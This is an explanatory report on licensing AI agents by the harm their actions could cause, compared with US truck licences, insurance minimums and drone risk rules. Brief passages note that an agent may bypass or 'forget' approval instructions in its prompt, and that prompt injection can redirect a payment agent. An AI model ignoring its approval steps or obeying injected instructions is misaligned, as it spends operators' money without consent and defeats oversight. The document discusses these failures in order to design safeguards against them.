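# Licensing AI agents by the damage their actions can cause

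## What a licence tied to possible damage would mean for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, through software or equipment, toward a goal someone has set. A licence tied to possible damage would give legal permission to use such an agent, with stricter requirements for agents whose actions could do more harm. Road law already takes this approach by requiring car drivers to get a further licence before they drive a heavy truck or a bus. Many current and proposed AI rules are instead based on how much computation went into training a model or on what the model can do in tests.

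Suppose a company uses one model to run two agents. One has read-only access to a folder of internal meeting transcripts and writes summaries of them. The other reads incoming invoices and pays them from the company's bank account. A bad summary usually leads to an awkward correction, though the harm is greater if the meeting was confidential and the summary goes to the wrong colleague. A bad payment can drain the account, and the company may never recover the money. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, draws almost the same contrast, between an agent that executes financial transactions and one that summarises internal meetings. A rule based on the model would treat the two agents alike, because the training computation and the score on any test of the model are the same for both.

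### Agents, tool calls and permissions

There is no settled definition of an agent. IMDA says agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps to pursue a goal the user has defined. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and act within some environment. On either definition, the model is only one component of an agent, alongside instructions, usually some memory, and the tools through which the model affects anything outside itself.

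A language model on its own produces text. To let it act, a developer connects it to tools, such as a mail client or a payment service. The model can then write a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and supplies the inputs, such as a payee and an amount. The surrounding software passes the request to the tool and returns the result, which the model uses in its next step. Paying one invoice might take four tool calls: opening the email, reading the attachment, looking up the supplier's bank details and submitting the payment. Only the last call moves money, but a mistake in any of the first three can send it to the wrong place.

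Whether a tool call succeeds depends on the agent's permissions, which are what it is technically able and allowed to do in a given system. The bank's software checks the credential sent with the request, then makes the payment or refuses it. IMDA sorts permissions partly by where the agent can act (a sealed test environment, the organisation's own systems, or outside services) and partly by whether it can only read data or can also change it. Together these determine the agent's reach, meaning the accounts, records, systems, money or people that its actions can affect. Permissions are harder to sort for "computer use" agents, whose main tool is a computer and browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, so a list of approved tools is a poor guide to what it can do. Its reach depends largely on which accounts it can log in to.

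Permission to pay is separate from a duty to ask before paying. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares an agent that can use only a calculator and may run all day without supervision with an agent that has many tools and may stop to consult its user. The calculator agent has more autonomy but can affect far less. For a licensing scheme, it matters how the duty to ask is enforced. Approval limits what an agent can do if the payment system rejects any transfer that a human hasn't approved, but a written instruction to ask first leaves the agent's permissions as wide as before. In advice on deploying OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing approval in the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

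Consumers now routinely grant permissions like these. OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. They required a $100 plan until 2 December 2026, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Each Dot works from a separate cloud computer with a browser, and plugins can link it to any of over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). It can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

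OpenAI has put some limits on what Dots can do. They request the user's approval before taking sensitive actions and before completing purchases through Wallet, a feature for US subscribers. A separate view lets users stop or redirect work in progress. According to OpenAI's launch material, a Dot uses read-only tools when it looks for ways to help in the background. That material is quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells a rival product. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

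One subscriber might connect only a calendar, while another connects an email account, a password manager and a means of payment. Both have bought the same product at the same price and have the same legal obligations, but only the second has an agent that can write to strangers in the owner's name and spend the owner's money. Dots also illustrate the reverse of the invoice example. Forlini reports that OpenAI now routes different tasks to different underlying models, some of them cheaper to run than its top model. One agent with one set of permissions may therefore run on several models in a week, which would make it hard to specify which model a model-based licence covers.

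### What a licence is, and what it is not

A licence is legal authority to do something otherwise forbidden. It is granted in advance, on conditions, and can be withdrawn. Licensing agents that pay invoices, for example, only makes sense if running one without a licence is illegal. The natural licence holder is the operator, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it permissions, although a scheme could also place duties on the model's developer.

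Registration requires less than licensing. A number plate lets the police identify a car's owner but doesn't show that the owner can drive. A register of agents would similarly link each agent to someone answerable for it, without any official judging whether the agent was fit for its job.

In certification, a competent body examines a product or a person and attests that it meets a standard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates", which a third-party body would issue to developers to inform other developers and other agents about how an agent behaves. An uncertified agent would be unlawful only if another rule required certification, so a licensing authority might well make a certificate one of its conditions for a licence.

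Technical permission is easy to confuse with a licence because people use the word "authorised" for both. They differ in the same way as car keys and a driving licence. A driver needs the keys to drive at all and the licence to drive lawfully. An operator could give an agent full access to a bank account without any legal authority to do so, and the bank's software would not detect this unless somebody had built a check for it.

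Liability determines who pays after damage occurs. Unlike a licence, it requires no approval beforehand, but it gives operators a reason to take care because they expect to pay for the damage they cause. That may be enough where losses are modest and the operator is solvent. Liability is less effective where the loss exceeds everything the operator owns, or where money can't repair it. The argument for a licence is strongest in those cases, and a scheme based on possible damage would target them.

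### Hazard, exposure, likelihood and severity

"Possible damage" combines several ideas that safety engineers usually separate. A hazard is anything that could do harm. Exposure is who or what the hazard could harm. Likelihood is the probability of that harm over a stated number of trips, actions or years, and severity is how bad the harm would be.

When a tanker carries petrol through a town, the hazard is the fuel and the moving mass of the truck. The exposure is the other road users and the people in the houses along the route. Taking a bypass reduces the exposure but doesn't make the fuel any less flammable. The likelihood is the chance of a crash and a spill on a given trip. The severity is the extent of the deaths, injuries and burnt property that would follow.

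For the agent that pays invoices, the hazard is the power to send money out of the account. The exposure is the balance it can draw on and the staff and suppliers waiting to be paid from it. The likelihood is the chance that a payment goes wrong, which could happen if the model misreads an amount, a fraudster submits a convincing fake invoice, or an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a document (prompt injection). The severity is the sum the company fails to recover, plus any further harm from losing it. A limit of $500 a day reduces exposure and severity but doesn't make the model less error-prone.

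IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, impact being its word for severity. The simplest such function multiplies them, which gives the expected loss:

expected loss per action = likelihood of harm × severity of harm

Two AI agents can have the same expected loss per action even though one can do far more damage with a single mistake. Suppose one agent writes summaries, and one in 100 contains a mistake that costs $10 of staff time to fix. Suppose another makes payments, and one in 100,000 irrecoverably sends $10,000 to a thief. Both have an expected loss of 10 cents per action, but one bad payment does a thousand times the damage of one bad summary. A small firm that could afford many bad summaries might not survive a few such payments.

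A licence tied to possible damage would sort agents mainly by hazard, exposure and severity. An authority can estimate these before the agent has done anything, from the permissions the operator intends to give it. Likelihood is harder to know in advance, and many licence conditions, such as testing or supervision, exist to reduce it. Because the licence would depend on severity, even a very reliable agent with access to a large account would face the stricter requirements, which some operators will find unfair. Road law similarly requires a driver with a spotless record to hold a heavy-vehicle licence before driving a heavy vehicle.

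Impact and likelihood can't be completely separated. In IMDA's list of factors, access to sensitive data and the reversibility of an agent's actions affect impact, while autonomy and task complexity affect likelihood. Access to external systems appears under both. An agent with this access can leak data or disrupt other people's services, which makes a failure more severe, and it also encounters untrusted material that may contain an attack, which makes a failure more likely. A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as "possible" damage, because almost any agent could cause a disaster in some imaginable scenario. For example, a wrong summary could mislead a board into approving a ruinous merger. A workable scheme has to set a limit short of the worst imaginable outcome, and people will disagree about where to set it.

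### Whether such a licence exists

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have a general licence for AI agents, with or without tiers that require more of operators as the damage their agents could cause rises. This is more certain for Britain and the United States than for the European Union and China.

The closest thing to a licence tied to possible damage is in British finance. On 24 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, set out what it expects of companies that build or deploy agents. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026) reports its central point: a company may need authorisation once its agent goes beyond giving information and acts, by moving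 money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Banks stay fully responsible for agents they get from outside suppliers, and the FCA says it will use its powers against companies that provide regulated services without approval.

FCA authorisation is a licence, and an AI agent's actions can trigger the need for it. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, some products will need authorisation at launch and others may come to need it later. A duty based on actions should work this way. For example, a budgeting assistant that gains the power to make transfers may need authorisation even if its underlying model has not changed. But the requirement the FCA describes covers only financial services and depends on the kind of activity. The reports of its guidance do not mention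 stricter requirements for agents that can move larger sums.

American officials have relied on existing licences. Rohit Chopra, who heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said in November that licensing rules still apply when companies use AI, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules*. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes state attorneys general taking a similar position on professional licensing, consumer protection and privacy law.

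The new proposals in Congress take other approaches. In September, after an OpenAI breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill to create security standards for companies (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). Their Stop Rogue AI Act seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). Such standards could support a licence but are not themselves a licence. A Senate draft from the same month would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft therefore applies to the model, which is the same whether an agent uses it to summarise meetings or pay invoices.

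Applying existing licences to AI agents would make use of authorities and penalties that are already in place. But those licences cover work that had proved dangerous when people did it, such as lending money or practising medicine. Deleting a company's customer records has never required a licence, because few employees could delete all of them in a minute by mistake. An operator who gives an agent permission to do so today may face claims afterwards under privacy or consumer law, but none of the licensing rules described here would require the operator to get approval first.

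## How road licences depend on mass, passengers and cargo

In the United States, a person needs a commercial driver's license (CDL) to drive a heavy truck, a large bus or a vehicle with dangerous cargo for business. States issue the licence under federal minimum standards. Vehicles fall into three groups, mainly by weight, and drivers add endorsements to the basic licence for particular risks, such as carrying passengers or explosives.

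### The problem before 1986

Before the CDL existed, a person in much of the country could take the road test in a small sedan and then legally drive a tractor-trailer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1986) found that 19 states and the District of Columbia did not require applicants to show they could handle the type of vehicle they meant to drive. The other 31 states had separate licences for different classes of vehicle, but their weight cutoffs varied. Virginia's was 40,000 pounds, according to *The Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1986 and Classified Driver Licensing*, and only 12 states tested drivers in the kind of heavy vehicle they would drive.

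Drivers could also hold licences from several states at once. The Federal Highway Administration's *Commercial Driver's License Effectiveness Study* (1999) describes how this let them spread their convictions across several driving records, so that no single record showed every conviction.

Congress addressed both problems in the Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1986. The act made it illegal to hold more than one licence and required states to test truck and bus drivers for the type of vehicle they planned to drive. Drivers have needed a CDL since 1 April 1992, according to *Commercial Driver's License Program (CDL/CDLIS)*, a history by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). States could excuse experienced drivers with good records from the new driving test. The NTSB had also called for compulsory formal training, which the federal government did not require until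 February 2022.

### Three groups of vehicle

The groups are in *§ 383.91 Commercial motor vehicle groups*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations:

- Group A covers combinations of vehicles with a total weight rating of 26,001 pounds or more, if the towed part has a rating above 10,000 pounds. The usual example is a tractor-trailer.
- Group B covers single vehicles with a rating of 26,001 pounds or more, such as dump trucks and city buses. They may tow a trailer of up to 10,000 pounds.
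- Group C covers vehicles that fit neither description but either have room for 16 or more people, including the driver, or carry hazardous materials.

A small truck full of parcels belongs to none of these groups, and its driver needs only an ordinary licence.

The weight rating is the loaded weight that the manufacturer specifies for the vehicle, so a truck rated at 33,000 pounds is in Group B even when it is empty. The definitions in *Commercial Driver's License Standards; Requirements and Penalties* (2025) also use the actual weight if it is higher, so a carrier can't avoid the rule by overloading a truck with a low rating. Similarly, the rule for buses depends on how many people a bus could carry, even when some seats are empty. The rule for cargo, however, depends on what the vehicle is carrying at the time, so the same small truck may need a commercial driver when it carries chlorine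 but not when it carries furniture.

A Class A licence covers vehicles in Groups A, B and C, and a Class B licence covers Groups B and C. In both cases, the driver still needs any endorsement required for the vehicle. To move up a group, a driver has to pass the tests for the higher group.

New drivers start with a learner's permit. They must be at least 18 and score at least 80 percent on a general knowledge test of at least 30 questions. They then practise on public roads with a CDL holder sitting beside them, or just behind them in a bus, and must hold the permit for at least 14 days before taking the driving test. A learner may drive a heavy truck with ordinary freight but may not carry the loads that would make a mistake most harmful: hazardous materials, liquid in a tank, or passengers other than people such as instructors and examiners.

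The licence rules have many exceptions. States must exempt military drivers, and they may exempt firefighters and many farmers, although a fire engine is as heavy as other trucks in Group B. The exemptions reflect the value of the work and the politics of farming, as well as the danger. States may also waive the hazardous materials test for part-time drivers who carry less than 500 pounds of Fourth of July fireworks in a small vehicle between 30 June and 6 July.

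### Endorsements and restrictions

An endorsement is an addition to a licence that lets the holder drive a particular type of vehicle or carry a particular type of load. According to FMCSA's *Drivers*, the passenger and school bus endorsements each require a knowledge test and a driving test, while those for tank vehicles, hazardous materials, and double or triple trailers require only a knowledge test. A school bus driver needs both the passenger and school bus endorsements, according to the Colorado DMV's guide to licence classes.

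Drivers must also complete training that meets a federal standard before they get their first Class A or Class B licence, or their first passenger, school bus or hazardous materials endorsement. Tank and multiple-trailer endorsements have no separate training requirement.

For hazardous materials, the state also needs approval from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens airline passengers. Congress added this check in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. It addresses the risk that a skilled and knowledgeable driver might intend to use the cargo as a weapon, which a driving test can't detect.

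The tank and hazardous materials endorsements are easy to confuse because many vehicles need both. The tank endorsement applies to commercial vehicles with tanks that each hold more than 119 gallons and together hold at least 1,000. A milk tanker needs only this endorsement, because milk moves around as the truck brakes and turns but is not hazardous. A truck carrying enough drums of pesticide needs only the hazardous materials endorsement. A gasoline tanker needs both, and states mark the combination on the licence with the letter X.

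Restrictions limit which vehicles a licence holder may drive, usually because of the vehicle used in the test. Someone who tests in a truck with an automatic transmission may not drive a manual one, and someone who tests in a vehicle without full air brakes may not drive one that has them. A Class A driver who earned the passenger endorsement in a Group B bus can drive only Group B and Group C buses. The licence thus covers roughly what the driver has shown an examiner, and a driver who wants a restriction lifted has to take another test.

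### When cargo triggers the requirement

For licensing, a load usually counts as hazardous only if the truck must display placards, the diamond-shaped warning signs on its sides and ends. If it must, the driver needs a CDL with a hazardous materials endorsement, however small the truck. *§ 172.504 General placarding requirements* divides dangerous goods into two tables.

The first table lists materials that require placards in any quantity, including poison gases, materials that become dangerous when wet, and the more dangerous classes of explosives. For example, a vehicle carrying a single cylinder of chlorine needs placards.

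The second table lists more common goods, such as flammable liquids, flammable gases and corrosives. A truck carrying these in drums or cans needs placards only when their combined weight, including packaging, reaches 1,001 pounds. Different materials count toward the same total, so a truck with 600 pounds of solvent and 300 pounds of acid is below the cutoff, but another 200 pounds of either would put it over. The cutoff doesn't apply to large containers, so a fuel tanker needs placards even when it is nearly empty.

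A rule based only on placards would miss some of the most dangerous cargo. Infectious substances are in the second table, but their placard entry is "none", so even a truckload of them would not trigger the licence requirement. The licensing rules therefore also count any quantity of a "select agent or toxin", meaning anything on a federal list of dangerous germs and poisons that includes the Ebola virus and ricin. A small commercial van carrying a single vial of either can fall into Group C.

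The two kinds of trigger fit different kinds of harm. With gasoline, the size of the fire depends largely on the amount of fuel, so a weight cutoff makes sense. A small amount of a virus can start an outbreak, so no weight is low enough to be safe. The weight cutoff applies to each vehicle, so 1,800 pounds of solvent needs placards in one van but not when split evenly between two.

### Insurance that rises with the load

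Federal rules also require many carriers to show that they could pay for the damage they cause, usually through insurance. *Minimum Levels of Financial Responsibility for Motor Carriers* describes this requirement as a way to give carriers an additional incentive to operate safely and to ensure that they keep enough cover.

For-hire freight carriers need at least $300,000 of insurance cover if all their vehicles have weight ratings below 10,001 pounds and their cargo is not hazardous. With larger vehicles, the minimum is $750,000. It rises to $1 million for oil and many other hazardous materials, and to $5 million for the most dangerous loads, including explosives and hazardous substances in tanks of more than 3,500 gallons. A pickup truck carrying any quantity of the more dangerous explosives in interstate commerce also needs $5 million of cover, although its weight alone would put it in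 the lowest category.

Companies that carry passengers for hire across state lines need at least $1.5 million of insurance cover if the vehicle has up to 15 seats, including the driver's, and at least $5 million if it has 16 or more.

The federal freight rules cover a company that hauls other people's groceries for payment, but not a supermarket that moves its own groceries in an identical truck. That difference is hard to justify by the damage each truck could cause. The main freight schedule also still carries the date 1 January 1985, although regulators amended it as recently as July 2026. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so $750,000 now covers about a third of the harm it once did. A scheme for AI agents with dollar cutoffs would have the same problem unless the amounts rose with prices.

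### From a van to a bus to a fuel tanker

Suppose a driver delivers parcels in a van with a weight rating of 9,000 pounds, then drives a 16-seat bus rated below 26,001 pounds, and then a tractor-trailer that delivers gasoline. All three employers carry goods or passengers for hire across state lines.

| | Parcel van | 16-seat bus | Gasoline tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for extra requirements | None | Number of seats | Weight, tank and cargo |
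| Licence | Ordinary | Class C | Class A |
| Endorsements | None | Passenger | Tank and hazardous materials |
| Extra knowledge tests | None | General, passenger | General, combination vehicles, air brakes, tank, hazardous materials |
| Extra driving test | None | In a bus of this class | In a Group A combination |
| Federal training | None | Passenger | Class A, hazardous materials |
| Security check | None | None | TSA approval |
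| Minimum insurance | $300,000 | $5 million | $1 million |

The bus job and the tanker job each require a new driving test, so the driver must first get a learner's permit for each and wait at least another 14 days each time. The driver will normally also need a medical certificate for the bus. While learning to drive the tanker, the driver may use only an empty one, and any residue from hazardous materials must be cleared out first.

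Holding the Class C licence does help a little. In Georgia, for example, only applicants with a valid CDL can take the hazardous materials exam, according to the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Adding CDL Endorsements*. So the bus driver can take it straight away, but someone coming directly from the van can't.

The licensing requirements become stricter at each step, but the insurance minimum falls by $4 million from the bus to the tanker. Federal guidance reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§387.9 Financial responsibility, minimum levels* (2025) treats gasoline as oil, for which the minimum is $1 million. Carrying many other hazardous liquids in the same tank would require $5 million in coverage. A full gasoline tanker could surely do as much damage as a small bus, so the passenger and cargo minimums don't form one consistent scale of possible damage. Someone designing tiers for agents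 could easily make the same mistake by setting one scale for money and another for personal data without comparing them.

### Why mass serves as a stand-in for damage

A moving vehicle's energy depends on its mass and speed:

kinetic energy = ½ × mass × speed²

At the same speed, an 80,000-pound truck has 20 times the kinetic energy of a 4,000-pound car. At 60 miles per hour, the truck has about 13 million joules and the car about 650,000. In a crash, much of this energy goes into crushing metal and injuring people.

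Mass also affects who gets hurt. Suppose the truck and the car collide head-on at 50 miles per hour each and lock together. Because momentum is conserved, the wreck continues in the truck's direction at about 45 miles per hour. The truck slows by only 5 miles per hour, while the car goes from 50 in one direction to 45 in the other, a change of 95. The truck driver may walk away from a crash that kills everyone in the car. Truck drivers therefore have less reason than car drivers to be careful out of fear of injury, which strengthens the case for checking them in advance.

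Mass is also easy to check. The manufacturer sets the rating and prints it on a label, so a police officer can read it at the roadside without scales or any knowledge of the driver's history, and an employer can read it before hiring anyone. A direct estimate of the damage a truck might do would need assumptions about traffic, weather and the people nearby, which the carrier could dispute.

However, the official case for the CDL was mostly about skill. According to FMCSA's history, certain commercial vehicles require special skills and knowledge, and many drivers before 1986 may not have been qualified. Heavy vehicles are generally harder to drive as well as more destructive, so weight can serve as a measure of both. But cargo can make a vehicle more dangerous without making it harder to drive. A pickup handles the same with a box of explosives as with a box of books, and the extra requirements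 for explosives exist because of the damage they could do. Similarly, a more damaging action is often no harder for an AI agent, since a payment of $1 million can take exactly the same tool call as a payment of $10.

Mass is only a partial measure of the damage a vehicle can cause. Speed matters more, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. An 80,000-pound truck moving at 20 miles per hour has about the same kinetic energy as the car would have at 89. A vehicle's licence group doesn't change with its speed, and road law relies on speed limits to control that part of the risk.

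The groups also don't depend on the route, which determines much of the exposure. There are a few exceptions. For example, Alaska may waive the driving test for people who stay on isolated roads, if those roads don't connect to any highway that averages more than 499 vehicles a day.

Driver conduct doesn't affect which licence a truck requires, but a reckless driver may lose that licence. The alcohol limit in a commercial vehicle is 0.04 percent, half the usual limit for car drivers. A first conviction for drunk driving in such a vehicle disqualifies the driver for one year. If the vehicle had hazardous materials placards, the disqualification is three years even if nobody was hurt, so the penalty depends partly on the possible damage. A second conviction normally disqualifies the driver for life, although states may reduce this to ten years for drivers who complete rehabilitation.

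Any cutoff also separates vehicles that are almost identical. A truck rated at 26,001 pounds is no more dangerous in practice than one rated at 26,000, but the cutoff between them gives manufacturers and buyers a reason to stay just below it.

### How the European categories differ

The European Union also uses mass and passenger capacity, but its cutoffs are much lower. Under *Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), an ordinary category B licence covers vehicles of up to 3,500 kilograms (about 7,700 pounds) with room for no more than eight passengers. Category C1 covers trucks of up to 7,500 kilograms, and category C has no upper mass limit. Category D1 covers buses with up to 16 passengers, and category D covers larger ones.

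The US weight cutoff is more than three times the European one. A 7,000-kilogram delivery truck needs a C1 licence in Europe, but US federal rules require only an ordinary licence unless it carries hazardous materials. A 12-seat minibus normally needs a D1 licence in Europe and no CDL in the United States. US states may set stricter classes. Crash physics is the same in both places, so it can't determine the exact cutoff.

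Europe also relies more on age and experience. Drivers must qualify for category B before getting a truck or bus licence. The minimum age is normally 21 for category C and 24 for category D, though a certificate of professional competence lowers these to 18 and 21. The categories don't depend on cargo, but drivers who carry dangerous goods usually need a separate certificate under ADR, an international agreement on transporting such goods by road.

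The European categories for the lightest vehicles are based on speed and power. A moped's maximum design speed may not exceed 45 kilometres per hour. The smallest motorcycle category limits engine size, power and power-to-weight ratio. Mass alone would be a poor guide because two motorcycles of similar weight can have very different top speeds.

The 2025 directive also raises the weight limit for electric vehicles, whose batteries make them heavier. From 26 November 2027, drivers who have held a category B licence for two years may drive vehicles of up to 4,250 kilograms that run on electricity or other alternative fuels. At the same speed, a vehicle at the new limit has 21 percent more kinetic energy than one at the old limit. The new limit will also apply to motorhomes, but their drivers must first take a training course or pass a test.

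The directive's recitals justify the allowance for electric vehicles by the need to cut emissions and by the vehicles' greater mass. They do not say that these vehicles do less damage in a crash. The European Commission must report by 26 November 2030 on whether the allowance has affected road safety.

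## How the same approach was applied to drones and driverless trucks

Drones and driverless trucks are the closest precedents for licensing AI agents, because software partly or fully controls them and the rules still get stricter as the possible damage grows. European regulators sort drone flights by the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. US regulators use weight and the injury a drone could cause by hitting someone. California's rules for driverless trucks depend on weight, passengers and cargo, as the rules for human drivers do, but the state issues the permit to the manufacturer.

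### How Europe assesses a drone flight

EU law puts drone flights into three categories. Simple flights with small drones are "open" and need no prior approval. Flights that carry people, or dangerous goods that pose a high risk to bystanders, are "certified" and face rules like those for ordinary aircraft. Flights between these two are "specific". Their operators need an authorisation from a national authority and usually have to complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), unless a standard scenario already covers the flight.

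The current version, SORA 2.5, is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The decision that adopted it, EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), also left version 2.0 in force. SORA 2.5 aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do. A simplified calculation shows what this target demands:

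deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × people in the crash area × chance that each of them dies

Suppose a drone crash would kill anyone within an area of 100 square metres. Over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.3 people on average, so the drone may lose control only once in 300,000 hours. Over fields with 3 people per square kilometre, it may lose control once in 300 hours, a thousand times as often.

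Few operators could prove such rates directly. SORA instead uses a ten-step process, with tables that convert the risk of a flight into safety requirements.

After describing the flight (step 1), the operator looks up its ground risk class, a number from 1 to 10 (step 2). The class depends on the drone's largest dimension, its top speed and the population density below. The top speed is the highest the drone's designer allows, even if the operator plans to fly slowly, because an out-of-control drone may exceed the planned speed. Truck licences similarly use the manufacturer's weight rating. The operator uses the population density of the most crowded part of the area where the drone might come down, including a buffer around the planned flight.

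The operator can then claim credit for measures that protect people on the ground (step 3). Each point represents a roughly tenfold reduction in risk. A drone that wouldn't break through the roof of a house earns a point if most people below are indoors. A parachute can earn one or two points, depending on how well it works and how good the evidence for that is. If the final class is still above 7, the flight belongs in the certified category.

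The operator next assesses the risk of hitting another aircraft by finding an air risk class from a to d, based on factors such as altitude, nearby airports and whether the land below is urban (step 4). The operator may then reduce the class, for example by flying only at certain times (step 5). Class a is airspace where crewed aircraft almost never fly. In the other classes, a drone that flies out of sight needs a way to detect and avoid aircraft, with stricter standards in busier airspace (step 6).

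A table combines the two classes into an assurance level from I to VI (step 7). In effect, each class implies a minimum level and the higher one applies, so an operator can't offset a high risk in the air with a low risk on the ground. The US insurance minimums for trucks and buses have no such common scale.

Step 8 covers containment, the measures that stop a drone from flying away into a more crowded area. Step 9 assigns requirements for 17 safety objectives, such as trained crew, sound maintenance and safe recovery from human error. At low robustness, the operator usually only has to declare that it meets an objective. At medium robustness, it normally has to supply evidence, and at high robustness the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim. In step 10, the operator assembles the evidence into a file for the authority.

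### One flight over fields and over a town

In this example, a drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) makes two flights beyond its pilot's sight, one over fields and one over a town. The fields have 3 people per square kilometre, which is typical of large farms in EASA's descriptions. The town has 3,000, typical of a suburb with houses on small plots and some low apartment blocks. Both flights are in air risk class b, so that only the ground risk differs.

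| | Fields | Town | Town, with credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ground risk class | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Credits | None | None | 1 for shelter, 1 for a parachute |
| Final ground risk class | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Assurance level | II | V | III |
| Objectives at high robustness | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Objectives at medium robustness | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Objectives at low robustness | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Objectives with no proof required | 6 | 0 | 1 |
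| Proof that the design is safe | Designer's statement | EASA type certificate | Designer's statement |

The drone, its software and its pilot are the same in all three columns. Over fields, the operator can declare compliance with most of the objectives that apply. Over the town, if the operator claims no credits, the drone needs a type certificate, the kind of design approval airliners have. The parachute and shelter credits remove that requirement, so an operator with a suitable drone would have a strong reason to claim both.

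The result also depends on the assumed class of the airspace. If the town's airspace were in class c, the assurance level could not fall below IV. The shelter credit alone would bring the flight down to that level, so the parachute would not lower it further. EASA would then have to verify the drone's design. The operator might get back to class b by posting observers to watch the sky.

A lower-risk flight can need stricter containment than a higher-risk one. This drone could travel 5.4 kilometres in three minutes at top speed, so the operator has to consider who is within that distance. If 60,000 people were attending an outdoor concert less than a kilometre from the flight area, the flight over fields would need high containment. The town flight at level V would need only low containment, because the drone has already met requirements strict enough to make it unlikely to fly away. An AI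 agent with modest permissions could pose a similar problem if it ran on the same network as a company's payroll system, because its own task would give little reason to make it reliable.

### US limits on flying over people

For small drones that stay within the pilot's sight, US law is simpler. Subpart D of Part 107, in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets four categories for flights over people:

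- Category 1 drones weigh no more than 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams, a limit many manufacturers build just beneath), including anything they carry. They may not have exposed rotating parts that could cut skin.
- Category 2 drones can be heavier, but a collision must not injure a person as severely as a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy. They also may not have exposed parts that could cut skin.
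- Category 3 drones have a limit of 25 foot-pounds and the same rule on rotating parts. They may not fly over open-air crowds. They may fly over other people only at a closed site where everyone has been warned, or while passing without lingering.
- Category 4 drones have no fixed energy limit but need an airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

A one-pound weight gains 11 foot-pounds of energy by falling 11 feet, ignoring air resistance. A 10-kilogram drone at 30 metres per second has about 3,300 foot-pounds, far more than either limit. But the limits apply to the injury, so a drone that crumples on impact may pass with more energy than a rigid object could.

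Category 1 therefore uses weight as a stand-in for damage, while Categories 2 and 3 measure severity more directly. The direct measure allows more designs but requires testing or analysis, whereas anyone can check a drone's weight with kitchen scales. Category 3 also allows drones that could cause a worse injury, provided that people are less exposed to them. A similar rule for AI agents might set a higher payment limit for an agent that can pay only suppliers a person has already approved.

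### Permits and certificates in the proposed Part 108

Part 107 does not suit drones that inspect long pipelines or deliver parcels across a city, because the pilot soon loses sight of them. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, operators now rely on waivers for such flights, and the proposed Part 108 would replace those waivers with standard rules.

Part 108 was not yet final in early December 2026. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. A White House office had been reviewing the draft since 10 July and still had it on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). One contested provision would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, except over the most densely populated areas.

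The proposal would create permits for smaller, lower-risk operations and certificates for complex operations, larger aircraft and flights over people, according to NBAA (2025), a business aviation association. Certificates would involve more thorough FAA review and oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

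The weight limit for a permit would depend on the job. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gives limits of 55 pounds for package delivery and 1,320 pounds for agriculture. The agricultural limit is presumably higher because a farm drone would be more likely to crash into crops than into people. Neither kind of approval would allow a drone to carry passengers.

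### California's rules for driverless trucks

California barred autonomous vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more until 28 April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the end of the ban in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new rules for heavy autonomous trucks start at the same weight. Human drivers hauling ordinary freight need a commercial licence only from 26,001 pounds, so a person can drive a 15,000-pound delivery truck on an ordinary licence, but the same truck falls under the heavy-truck rules if it is autonomous.

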